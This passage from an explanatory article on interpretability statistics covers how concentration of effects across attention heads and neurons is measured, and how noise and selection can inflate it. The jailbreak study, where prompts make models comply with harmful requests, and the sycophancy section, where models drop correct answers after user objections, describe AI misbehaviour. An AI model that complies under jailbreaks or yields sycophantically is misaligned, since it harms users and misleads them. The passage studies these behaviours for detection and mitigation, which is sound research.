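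The area under the curve is 0.242 in the example, so G is 1 − 0.484, or 0.52. More simply, G is half the average gap between the scores of two randomly drawn components, divided by the average score. In the example, the average gap is 10.3 and the average score is 10. With N components, G can't exceed 1 − 1/N, which is 0.9 for ten heads.

The three measures can disagree sharply:

| Scores | Components to 80% | Effective number | Gini index |
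|---|---|---|---|
| The ten heads | 5 | 4.4 | 0.52 |
| The same scores, squared | 2 | 1.9 | 0.79 |
| The ten heads and 90 heads that score zero | 5 | 4.4 | 0.95 |
| One head with 50, 99 heads sharing another 50 equally | 61 | 4.0 | 0.49 |

Squaring the scores leaves their ranking unchanged but increases concentration on every measure. The top head's share rises from 40% to 71%. Researchers often have to choose between the two, since a vector's length and its squared length are both reasonable measures of size. A claim that "two heads carry 80%" is therefore incomplete without specifying which score was used.

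The 90 extra heads raise the Gini index, as dead neurons do, but don't change the first two measures. The Gini index therefore depends on which components researchers score. If the signal is in a few middle layers, scoring every head in the model will give a higher Gini index than scoring only those layers.

In the last row, the effective number is lower than for the original ten heads, which suggests more concentration, but it takes 61 heads to reach 80% of the total. Because the shares are squared, the one large head dominates the effective number, and the 99 small ones barely affect it even though they hold half of the total. The effective number can therefore be low even when a large part of the signal is in the tail.

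### Signed scores and the choice of denominator

When some heads work against the right answer, their negative scores cancel part of the positive ones. Suppose the heads with scores of 20 and 10 instead score −20 and −10, and the rest stay the same. The positive scores then add up to 70 and the negative ones to −30, for a net total of 40.

If the heads are ranked from the most positive to the most negative, the top head already holds 100% of the net total. The cumulative share curve then climbs to 175% at the eighth head, before the two negative heads bring it back down to 100%. Dividing by the positive total or by the sum of absolute values gives very different answers:

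| Denominator | Total | Combined share of the two most positive heads (40 and 8) | Heads needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 40 | 120% | 1 |
| Positive scores only | 70 | 69% | 4 |
| Absolute values | 100 | 48% | 5 |

When heads are ranked by absolute value, the five needed to reach 80% include the two that oppose the answer. "Two heads carry about 70% of the effect" would be true with only one of the three denominators.

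In real models, the gap can be much larger. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the contributions opposing the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net total. If the net is 1, the opposing contributions add up to 7, the supporting ones to 8 and the absolute values to 15. For each prediction, it took between 3,000 and 200,000 components to reach 90% of the absolute total, but dozens to reach 90% of the net.

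Oskin regards the larger count as wrong, arguing that most of the opposing contributions are a side effect of carrying information between layers and that the net is what the model writes as its prediction. The arithmetic alone can't establish this. In the typical case above, components that supply 90% of the net contribute only 0.9 of the 8 units of support, or 11%. The remaining 7.1 units are almost cancelled by the 7 units of opposition, and the small count depends on treating this cancellation as irrelevant. The test in which eight components produced the same token is better evidence that most of the rest can be left out at that position.

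Shares of the net total can also be unreliable, because the net can be close to zero. If the positive scores add up to 70 and the negative ones to −69, the net is 1, and a head with a score of 40 accounts for 4,000% of it.

The right denominator may also be a total that includes components that weren't scored. Suppose the original ten heads contribute 100 units to a logit difference of 200, and the feed-forward blocks supply the rest. As a share of the whole effect, the heads' curve levels off at 50% and never reaches 80%. Goswami and colleagues make a similar change to the denominator of the Gini index for networks of people or other items. In a ring of 1,000 people who each know two neighbours, everyone has the same number of connections, so the ordinary Gini index is 0. Their version uses the number of possible connections as the denominator, and it is 0.998 because the ring has only 0.2%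 of them.

### Dividing by the largest score

In *Configurable Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored the neurons of the chat models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct by their activations and the lengths of their output vectors. They report that 80% of neurons have a normalised score below 0.2, and describe this as a long-tail distribution in which only a few neurons significantly affect a feed-forward block's output.

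The 80% figure is a value of the distribution function, so it depends on how the scores were normalised. Xiao and colleagues don't say how they normalised theirs, but they take the output-length score from Zhang and colleagues, who divided it by the maximum because average output lengths differ between layers. If Xiao and colleagues did the same, 80% of neurons scored less than a fifth of the maximum.

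A single extreme score can change such a figure. Dividing the ten heads' scores by the top score, 40, puts six of them below 0.2. If the top head scored 80 and the other scores stayed the same, eight would be below 0.2.

The figure also puts little limit on how the total score could be shared among neurons. If the lower 80% of neurons scored zero, the top fifth would hold 100% of the total. In a layer with 14,336 neurons, the top fifth would hold only 22% if the lower 80% scored 0.19, one neuron scored 1 and the rest of the top fifth scored 0.21.

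Xiao and colleagues' masking test is stronger evidence. For each token and layer, they masked the lowest-scoring neurons and measured the model's loss on seven kinds of data, including code, mathematics and translation. Performance barely declined when they masked the lowest 70% of neurons ranked by activation, or the lowest 80% ranked by output length. The test gives a top-k curve in which the top k neurons are kept, and it shows that most neurons are dispensable on any one token. The remaining 20% is still about 2,900 neurons per layer in the Llama model.

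### Six criteria for a measure of concentration

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tried to determine which measure is best by listing six criteria a good one should meet. Four come from work on the distribution of wealth and two from signal processing.

| Criterion | Change to the scores | Measured concentration should | Does the effective number comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
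| Robin Hood | Move part of a higher score to a lower one without reversing their order | Fall | Yes |
| Scaling | Multiply every score by the same positive number | Stay the same | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to every score, if the scores are unequal | Fall | Yes |
| Cloning | Add an exact copy of every component | Stay the same | No |
| Bill Gates | Keep raising one score that is already large enough | Rise | Yes |
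| Babies | Add a component that scores zero | Rise | No |

Of the 15 measures they compared, only the Gini index met all six criteria. Counting zeros fails Robin Hood, for example, because moving score between two nonzero components may leave the count unchanged. The Hoyer measure, a rescaled ratio of two vector norms, fails only Cloning. The number of components needed to reach 80%, which was not among the 15, fails Cloning and Babies and often stays the same when other criteria require a change.

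Hurley and Rickard's 2008 comparison wrongly lists one of its 15 measures, ℓ²/ℓ¹, as failing Rising Tide. This measure divides the square root of the sum of squares by the sum. The effective number is 1 divided by the square of this ratio, so the error affects it too. Adding 0.5 to each of the scores 1, 3 and 5 lowers the ratio from 0.66 to 0.64, as the criterion requires. Adding a positive constant lowers the ratio for any unequal scores, because the square of their sum is always less than the number of scores times the sum of their squares.

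The Gini index is also not the only measure that meets all six. In the published version of the paper, Hurley and Rickard (2009) name a second, the pq-mean. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, prove the same for a closely related measure, the PQ Index. With its two settings at 1 and 2, this index equals

1 − √(n_eff / N)

The effective number therefore meets all six criteria once it is divided by the number of components. For the ten heads, this PQ Index is 0.33, and with the 90 zeros it is 0.79. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) constructs a family of measures that meet the criteria, including the Gini index, so the criteria narrow the choice of measure but don't determine it.

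They also don't suit every question about model components. Cloning is the most doubtful, and Hurley and Rickard call it arguable for some applications. They include it because a measure should stabilize as one draws more values from the same distribution, but the heads of a model aren't a sample from something larger. If a model had two copies of each of the ten heads, the Gini index would stay at 0.52, while the effective number would double to 8.9 and it would take nine heads to reach 80%, so someone who has to inspect or monitor each important head would have nearly twice as much work.

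Cloning makes more sense when the question is what fraction of a model matters. Oskin reports both a count and a fraction for 12 models made by others, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Between 2 and 16 components were enough to produce a prediction. Traced back through the layers, a prediction drew on 1–3% of the model in total. That percentage didn't grow with model size, but a constant percentage of a larger model contains more components.

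The Babies property, which says that adding zero scores raises measured concentration, is useful when zero-scoring components matter. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, an expert that receives no tokens is wasted capacity. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) uses the Gini index to measure how unevenly such models spread their work over experts. In the deepest layers of two base models, the index rose sharply for Hebrew but not for English. The number of experts in a layer is fixed, so added zeros can't explain the difference. They could explain a difference between heads and neurons, or between models of different sizes, because the number of components can vary.

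The choice of baseline matters because of Rising Tide. Suppose the ten scores are points of probe accuracy above a chance level of 50%, so the accuracies range from 90% down to 52%. The Gini index is 0.52 for the points above chance and 0.09 for the raw accuracies. Without subtracting the baseline, even a very uneven set of probes looks nearly equal, though subtracting it doesn't make the scores additive.

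Scaling removes differences in units, but it also removes any information about the size of the effect. Ten heads that together shift a logit by 0.01 can have the same Gini index as ten that shift it by 10. Hurley and Rickard also assume that a measure uses only the magnitudes of the scores. The ten heads therefore have a Gini index of 0.52 whether the heads with scores of 20 and 10 support the answer or oppose it, even though the net effect is 100 if they support it and 40 if they oppose it.

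## How much concentration arises from chance and selection

Components that carry no signal still get unequal scores because every measurement contains some error, and sorting puts those whose scores were raised most by error first. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, notes that "a ranking of 1,600 heads always has a top". A long-tail profile is therefore evidence of concentration only if it is steeper than chance would produce. Selecting the top components can also inflate their scores, which makes those scores unreliable.

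### The profile of pure noise

Suppose that no component matters and that each score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. Rescaling all the scores leaves their shares unchanged, so we can set the standard deviation to 1. The top 10% of components by absolute score then lie more than t = 1.645 from zero, and the top 20% lie more than t = 1.282 from zero. If φ is the density of the normal distribution, the top group's share of the absolute total is

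(∫ xφ(x) dx from t to ∞) / (∫ xφ(x) dx from 0 to ∞) = φ(t) / φ(0) = exp(−t²/2)

because xφ(x) is the slope of −φ(x). This gives 26% for the top 10% and 44% for the top 20%. For squared scores, integration by parts gives a share of

q + 2tφ(t)

where q is the fraction of components in the group. The top 10% hold 0.10 + 0.34, or 44%, and the top 20% hold 0.20 + 0.45, or 65%.

The Gini index is half the average gap between two scores, divided by the average score. If x and y are independent standard normal draws, the gap between their squares is |x² − y²| = |x − y| × |x + y|. The two factors are independent and average 2/√π each, so the average gap is 4/π. The average squared score is 1, so the Gini index is 2/π, or 0.64. For absolute scores, the gap is the smaller of |x − y| and |x + y|, which averages 0.66. The average absolute score is 0.80, so the index is √2 − 1, or 0.41.

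| Profile of pure noise | Absolute scores | Squared scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 10% | 26% | 44% |
| Share of the top 20% | 44% | 65% |
| Components needed to reach 80% | 50% of them | 32% of them |
| Effective number of components | 64% of them | 33% of them |
| Gini index | 0.41 | 0.64 |

If the top fifth of heads holds 65% of a squared score, that is therefore the same share that noise alone would produce. Averaging over 100 times as many prompts makes every noise score about ten times smaller but leaves the shares and the Gini index unchanged. The effective number is more informative. For 1,024 heads of pure noise, it is about 650 with absolute scores and 340 with squared ones, so normally distributed noise could not plausibly produce a value of five.

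*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average Gini index of 0.62 within the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, for scores of how much each head helps to retrieve a fact from a long prompt. Normal noise would give absolute scores like these an index of only 0.41, but the index for pure noise rises to 0.63 if a quarter of the heads have errors seven times as large as the rest. The index alone therefore can't rule out noise in Qwen3-1.7B, but other results do. The ranking of heads was stable, and knocking out the top heads destroyed retrieval, while knocking out random ones did far less damage.

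### The best of 1,024 uninformative heads

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of 1,024 heads, the number in Llama-3.1-8B, and tests the probes on 200 new items, half with each answer. If no head carries any signal, each probe has an even chance of being right on each item. Its accuracy then averages 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. The largest of 1,024 independent normal draws lies on average 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best head's expected accuracy is

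50% + 3.25 × 3.5% ≈ 61%

The tenth-best head scores about 58%, and roughly two-thirds of the heads score within 3.5 percentage points of 50%. Although none of these heads is useful, plotting them in order of score shows what looks like a few specialists followed by a long tail.

The effect grows with the number of components and shrinks with the number of test items. The best of the model's 458,752 neurons would get roughly two-thirds of the same 200 items right by chance. With 2,000 items, the best of the 1,024 heads would get only about 54% right.

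The calculation assumes that the heads' errors are independent, but they are probably correlated, because real heads read from the same residual stream. If the scores of every pair of heads have correlation ρ, the expected lead of the best head over the average head shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the best head's expected score falls from 61% to 58%. If all the heads are copies of one another, they all get the same score, which is 50% on average. However, a favourable set of test items could then put all 1,024 heads at 55%, which might look like a weak signal spread across the whole model.

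Selection is a bigger problem when one outcome is rare. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, studied jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model comply with harmful requests. They inserted a short fixed sequence into each prompt and measured how strongly each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attended to it. They then tested whether a head's attention could separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

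Only 27 of the 100 jailbreaks succeeded, so the AUROC of an uninformative head has a standard deviation of about 0.065. The highest AUROC among 1,024 independent uninformative heads would average about 0.71. Luo, Deng and colleagues don't quote any single head's result, because the maximum over so many heads can't be interpreted on the data used to select it.

The 20 heads that best detected harmful intent usually scored a failed jailbreak above a successful one, with an average AUROC of 0.12 for success. Across all heads, the correlation between AUROC for intent and AUROC for success was −0.85. Luo, Deng and colleagues call this pattern mostly mechanical, because it can arise without some heads specialising in intent and others in outcome. When they simulated outcomes that depended only on one overall score, with no specialised heads, the correlation still averaged −0.71. The observed correlation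 was stronger than this simulation could easily explain, but a second simulation with a different overall score could account for it.

### Choosing heads on one split and scoring them on another

The simplest protection against selection is to choose the heads on one part of the data and report their scores on another. The uninformative head that scored 61% on the first 200 items by chance should score about 50% on the next 200.

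A second split also helps when the signal is real. Suppose all 1,024 heads have a true accuracy of 60% and make independent errors. On 200 items, the best head will score about 71% and the worst about 49%, so a signal that all the heads carry equally will seem concentrated in a few. On new items, the best head and the others will all average 60%. The researcher has to rescore all the heads to see this, because rescoring only the best one would show that its lead over chance had shrunk, but not that the others do equally well.

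If a researcher uses the test items to choose among probes, that choice becomes part of the fitting, even if each probe was trained on separate data. An unbiased score then needs a third set of items. The sets must also be separate in content, because some of the luck can carry over if one contains a question and another contains a paraphrase of it. A fresh split from the same dataset cannot rule out a shortcut present throughout it, such as sycophantic replies being longer than the others.

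### Shuffled labels and random networks

Shuffling the labels shows how high the best head's score can get by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels among the items, repeats the whole analysis and records the best head's score. Doing this many times gives the distribution of best scores when labels and activations are unrelated. If the best score with the real labels is higher than 95% of these, it is significant at the usual 5% level. Statisticians call this a max-statistic correction.

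This permutation test doesn't assume that heads are independent, because shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, and heads that were copies of one another remain copies. *ConceptTracer* (2026), which matches neurons to concepts, uses permutation tests because they require only that the labels be exchangeable. For jailbreak outcomes, 22 of the 1,024 heads passed a max-statistic correction, compared with about five in a simulation without specialised heads. Some heads therefore seem to carry information about whether a jailbreak succeeds, but there is too little data to estimate how much any one head carries.

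The test can take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that 20 shuffles are enough to get a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1). However, 20 shuffles can't distinguish a strong result from a borderline one.

The shuffled analysis should include every choice that the researcher could have made. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) tested whether four heads in Gemma 4 31B that mattered in ablations were also among the best at copying text. All four ranked in the top 38 of 192 heads. If the ranks were random, the probability of this would be 0.0013. The study then also allowed two other scores and two other cutoffs, and took the most favourable result from each shuffle. The probability rose tenfold to 0.013, which is still small. The ablations had also picked out a fifth head, which ranked only 114th. Counting that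 head as a miss, with the original score and cutoff, gives a probability of 0.006.

Shuffling labels can test whether activations are related to a label, but not whether training created the relationship. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of brain regions tested, the standard analysis found regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper repeats the exercise on 300 sentences from film reviews, using BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Some individual activation patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, though correcting for multiple tests should remove those. A probe on whole layers was also more accurate than one would expect from a network that had learned nothing.

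A probe can succeed on a random network for reasons other than chance. The network still turns different words into different activations, so the probe can learn which words go with positive reviews. Shuffling the labels would break that link, so a probe trained on the real labels would look significant by comparison, even though the network is untrained. To find out what training added, researchers need to compare the trained network with a random one of the same design. For a claim about concentration, they could compare the scores across all heads or neurons, not only the best score.

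### Random sets of heads in the same layers

When ablating a chosen set of heads harms a model's performance, ablating other heads at the same depth might have done as much harm. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, therefore compares each chosen set with a random one that has the same number of heads in each layer and doesn't overlap with it. In a small model trained to recall a code word from earlier in the text, ablating four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%. Ablating four others from the same layer had no effect. The drop therefore depended on which heads were removed, at least compared with this one random set. Xu recommends drawing at least five random sets when their effects are large or unexpected.

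Saha Roy's study of Qwen3-14B shows why it is useful to match random comparison heads by layer. The model has 40 layers of 40 heads and writes each diagnosis code one character at a time. Ablating the eight heads that mattered most for a code's first letter removed 62% of the model's preference for that letter, while ablating eight random heads removed almost none. But the top 40 heads for this choice were all outside the first 12 layers, where about 30% of randomly drawn heads would be, so random heads from the same layers as the top heads would have been a stricter comparison.

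Some heads affect almost any output, so they can seem important to a task they have nothing to do with. Saha Roy also ran the analysis at points in ordinary prose where the model wasn't choosing a diagnosis code, and treated a random letter as the answer. Even after a correction for multiple tests, 309 heads had a significant positive effect and 282 had a significant negative one, together 37% of all heads. These effects were too common to be chance, but they were unrelated to diagnosis codes.

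A profile based on raw ablation effects could look concentrated only because a few heads affect everything. Saha Roy therefore subtracted each head's average effect at the neutral points from its effect on the real choices. Saha Roy also checked the correction by comparing one half of the neutral points with the other half, and found no significant heads.

### New samples of the same data

Researchers can use bootstrapping to test whether a ranking of heads depends on a few unusual items. They draw a new sample of the same size from the original items, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. They recompute the ranking, repeat the process, and count how often each head stays near the top.

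A ranking can look fairly stable under bootstrapping even if it is noise, because each new sample is drawn from the original items and shares their chance errors. For uninformative heads with independent errors, the original and resampled scores have a correlation of about 0.7. Scoring the heads on two separate halves of the items avoids this, since the correlation between the two sets of scores would be about zero. In Qwen3-1.7B, the ranking of retrieval heads from six samples had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from 32. Noise alone would give only about 0.4, even if the six samples were among the 32.

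Some methods also depend on a tool that has to be trained first, such as a dictionary of learned features. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) retrained its dictionaries for an image model with two further random seeds. The resulting rankings of heads had correlations of at least 0.989, and the method selected the same heads each time. In another model, InternVL, two runs chose the same heads in the shallowest layer selected, but in the deepest, only a quarter of the heads chosen by either run were chosen by both. InternVL was also the only model in which changing the selected heads had no effect, so the instability may mean that it had no small group of heads to find.

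A ranking of heads can be stable across samples and still reflect something other than the signal being studied. Heads that affect every output would stay at the top, and so would heads that track a shortcut in the dataset.

### New training runs

Retraining the model with a different random seed tests whether a profile comes from the architecture and the task or is specific to one set of weights. This safeguard requires the most compute, so most of the evidence comes from small models.

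Xu trained the code-word model six times. It learned the task every time but used different heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) similarly found that heads that attend to the previous token tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably between seeds.

Despite these results, the concentration in each model may not be due to chance. Before training, the heads in a layer are interchangeable, so head 3 is no more likely than head 7 to take on a given role. Instead of comparing heads by number, researchers can compare how influence is distributed across heads in each run, or match heads by what they do. If each run has four influential heads, the concentration is reproducible even if the numbers of those heads differ between runs.

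A head's depth may matter too. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), heads in the middle layers differed most between training runs, while the residual stream was much more stable. The heads that predicted sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B were mostly in the middle layers. Another training run might therefore put that signal in different heads and leave much the same information in the residual stream, though nobody has shown this for Gemma.

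### Two heads that dominate and twelve that matter

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used several of these safeguards on a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, by whether each came from a top quark. They trained it with five seeds and ablated each of the 16 heads in its four main layers, measuring how far the logit difference fell.

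Two heads stood out, with average effects of 1.49 and 1.47, but 12 of the 16 heads had effects significant at two standard deviations. Noise alone would produce fewer than one such head on average. Two heads therefore dominate in this model, although most of the others matter too. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.05, so an effect of 0.11 counted as significant even though it was only 7% of the largest. More precise measurements can increase the number of significant heads without changing each head's share of the total effect.

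The same head numbers ranked highest with all five seeds. This is surprising if each run started from fresh random weights, because any of the four heads in a layer could then have ranked first. If the runs shared some of their starting weights, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Rai and Ganguly then kept only the six highest-ranked heads and ablated the other ten. The AUROC was 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model. Bootstrapping gave an interval of 0.951 to 0.954, which measures the uncertainty in the AUROC for these six heads but doesn't show whether they are special. They chose and tested the heads on overlapping data, which probably matters little with 50,000 test jets and so few heads to choose from.

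A comparison with 200 random sets of six heads was more informative. The random sets had an average AUROC of 0.869, and eight of them did at least as well as the chosen six. If that 4% rate holds across all 8,008 possible sets, about 320 would match or beat the chosen one. The chosen six heads are clearly better than average, but many other sets of six would do just as well.

Rai and Ganguly didn't match the random sets by layer. Of the six chosen heads, two are in the first layer, three in the second and one in the fourth. Only 96 sets have that distribution, so testing all of them would show how much of the advantage comes from the particular heads and how much from their layers.

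## Few heads or neurons that tell two behaviours apart

Researchers often train probes to try to find the few components behind a behaviour. If a probe on a small part of the model can distinguish two behaviours, that part is enough to predict which one occurs, but it is harder to establish whether the rest of the model adds anything.

### From a sentiment neuron to truthfulness heads

The approach is older than today's language models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an earlier design that reads text one step at a time, with 4,096 memory units on 82 million Amazon reviews. They trained classifiers on these units with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, and noticed that a single unit tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with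 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value also made the network write positive or negative reviews.

Adding the other 4,095 units to this one raises accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points. Radford and colleagues inferred that this one unit holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. The comparison doesn't establish that, because a classifier trained on the other units alone might have done almost as well.

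In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues developed the search into a general method called k-sparse probing, which limits the probe to k neurons. These can be the neurons whose average activation differs most between the two classes, or those with the largest weights in an L1 probe trained on all neurons. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared the two selection methods on data with several correlated concepts. The L1 method did better for small k, but the difference in averages generally did better beyond a point somewhere between five and ten neurons, so how concentrated a signal looks depends partly on how the neurons were chosen.

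The best-known study of heads is *Inference-Time Intervention* by Li, Patel and colleagues (2023). They paired TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, making 5,918 pairs, and trained a probe on each head of LLaMA-7B to tell the true answers from the false ones. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on the 20% of pairs held out for validation. Luck can't explain that score, because with about 1,180 validation pairs, the best of 1,024 uninformative heads would beat chance by only about 5 points.

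Li, Patel and colleagues then trained a second probe on the best head and forced its direction to be orthogonal to the first probe's. The second probe still did better than chance, so even within one head the signal wasn't confined to one direction.

### Sycophancy in the heads and everywhere else

Genadi and colleagues used the same method to find their few sycophancy heads in Gemma-3-4B, and in Llama-3.2-3B the heads differed even more. In Gemma, the probes on whole layers reached 97.3% on the feed-forward outputs and 99.6% on the residual stream. They peaked around layers 10 and 15 but already did well in the early layers. The signal is therefore concentrated among the heads but present throughout the model.

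These figures don't conflict. A head's output is a much shorter vector than the residual stream, so its probe has fewer inputs. A probe on the residual stream can also combine many weak signals that no single head's probe could use.

The number of good heads also depends on the type of probe. When Genadi and colleagues replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, more heads in Gemma scored well. They suspect that some of these extra heads are merely correlated with sycophancy, because steering with the new probes worked less well. However, they steered with the weights of each network's final layer, which apply to the network's hidden units and not to the head's activation. Those weights don't define a meaningful direction for the head, so the steering result is little evidence about the extra heads.

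Steering means adding a vector to an activation while the model is writing. With a linear probe, the vector is the probe's weight vector w, scaled by a chosen strength α and a measure of spread σ:

steered activation = activation + α × σ × w / ‖w‖

A negative α should make the model less sycophantic. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the model dropped after the user objected.

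| Where the vector was added | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Best heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Feed-forward outputs, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Feed-forward outputs, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, even though the feed-forward probes were highly accurate. On the feed-forward outputs, steering along the probe's direction worked about as well as steering along a random one. In Llama, random vectors alone lowered the rate by 7 to 9 points, so the probe's direction clearly helped only when steering the heads.

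The evidence is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma. If the test set had 164 questions, which fits the percentages, steering the heads reduced dropped answers in Llama from 44 out of 85 to 21 out of 84, but in Gemma only from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90, which could easily be chance. Gemma's accuracy after the challenge did rise from 42.6% to 53.6%. On other question sets, the benefit ranged from 0.9 points on ARC, a set of school science questions, to 7.6 points on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, with both extremes in Gemma.

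The selected heads aren't specific to sycophancy either. About a third of the 32 best heads for sycophancy in Gemma were also among the 32 best for truthfulness. The probe directions for the two behaviours had an average similarity of −0.22. Steering towards truthfulness improved both the first and second answers without changing how often the model gave in.

### Heads that find the answer in a passage

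Some systems give the model a retrieved passage along with the question. The model may still give an answer that departs from the passage, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations*, call a context faithfulness hallucination. They looked for a sign of which words in the passage the model was using. For each head, they divided the attention a token receives by the attention that the whole passage receives:

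r_j = a_j / Σ a_i over all tokens i in the passage

This ratio leaves out the attention that heads often place on delimiters and other tokens outside the passage. Each token has one ratio per head, and a logistic regression takes these ratios as inputs.

Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on questions that a model got wrong without the passage and right with it. They labelled the tokens of the correct answer as "used" and other tokens in the passage as "unused". Across six Llama 2 and Mistral models, a classifier trained on one set of questions had an average AUROC above 0.99 on the other sets. With 100 training tokens, the AUROC still exceeded 0.96.

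About 5% of heads had large weights, and these were largely the same heads across 100 repetitions with different random seeds. When Huang and colleagues kept only the ten heads with the largest weights, accuracy was above 95% for every model and matched that of the full classifier. With the 100 heads with the smallest weights, accuracy stayed below 95%. On questions from other domains, the ten heads did better than all the heads. The full classifier may have overfit, which is easy with about a thousand inputs and a few hundred examples, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the other heads are harmful.

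The other heads also carried some of the signal. When Huang and colleagues ranked heads by how well each did alone, the 500 weakest, about half of all heads in LLaMA2-7B, together reached about 90% accuracy. In the Mistral models, most heads did well on their own, so the many small weights there partly reflect how the classifier distributed weight among useful heads.

This classifier was trained to separate answer tokens from other tokens in cases where the model succeeded, not to separate faithful answers from hallucinated ones. Huang and colleagues used it to raise the probability of words the ten heads attended to, which increased the share of exactly correct answers from 43.1% to 49.3% in LLaMA2-7B and from 57.8% to 58.4% in its chat version. This shows that the attention pattern contains useful information. It doesn't show that the model relies on those ten heads, because the method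 adjusts the output probabilities without changing the heads.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao and colleagues report that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can predict whether its answer is a hallucination.

They asked each model each of a set of general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each response, they measured every neuron's share of its block's output (their version of CETT) and averaged it separately over the answer words and the remaining words. Only the answer words of wrong responses counted as positive examples. They used the remaining words as negative examples to exclude neurons that are active throughout a response.

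A probe with an L1 penalty then selected the neurons. Gao and colleagues call those with positive weights H-neurons. They set the penalty's strength to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the H-neurons suppressed. The number of H-neurons therefore depends partly on this choice, which favours sets that can be suppressed with little loss of performance on TriviaQA.

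The selection also ignores the sign of each neuron's activation, because CETT measures only the length of the neuron's output. In gated models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. A neuron that outputs +v for true answers and −v for false ones would get the same score for both, so the probe couldn't select it.

Gao and colleagues tested the probes on new questions, with equal numbers of correct and hallucinated responses, and compared the probes with others trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The last two columns show results for questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist.

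| Model | Share of neurons | TriviaQA, random | TriviaQA, selected | Invented, random | Invented, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 61.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 61.1% | 81.0% | 57.4% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |
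| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.002% of the neurons is about nine, so 70.1% on TriviaQA is a good result for so few. But randomly chosen neurons also beat chance. In Mistral-7B, about 160 random neurons had 41% of the selected neurons' lead over chance on TriviaQA and 75% on invented things. Much of the signal can therefore be found almost anywhere in the feed-forward blocks.

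Gao and colleagues state that the selected neurons beat random ones in every setting, but Llama-3.1-8B is an exception on questions about invented things. The probe's accuracy there was 43.1% on a balanced test, which is worse than guessing, so it flagged correct responses as hallucinations more often than it flagged actual hallucinations. This could be chance if the test had fewer than about 200 items. Otherwise, the pattern the probe learned from quiz questions is partly reversed for invented things.

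These results also don't compare the selected neurons with all neurons, so they can't show how much the other neurons would add. A stricter test would remove the selected neurons, select a new set from the rest, and measure how far accuracy drops.

### What a second look at these neurons found

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the selection on Gemma-3-4B and MedGemma-4B, a medical version of the same model. Between two and nine of the 348,160 neurons were enough to detect hallucinations on all three question sets, but how well they did so varied widely. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.974 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.628 on NQ-Open, a set of questions from web users.

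Cavus and colleagues replicate the detection result but don't show that detection became stronger. They say their gaps on TriviaQA and BioASQ are larger than those in the original study, but the two studies calculate the gap differently. Theirs is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original is the accuracy of the selected neurons minus that of random neurons, which was 14.9 points for Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA.

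They then ran three checks on whether these particular neurons are special:

| Question set | Selected neurons | With a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | Average overlap between resampled selections | Also top-ranked by a dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
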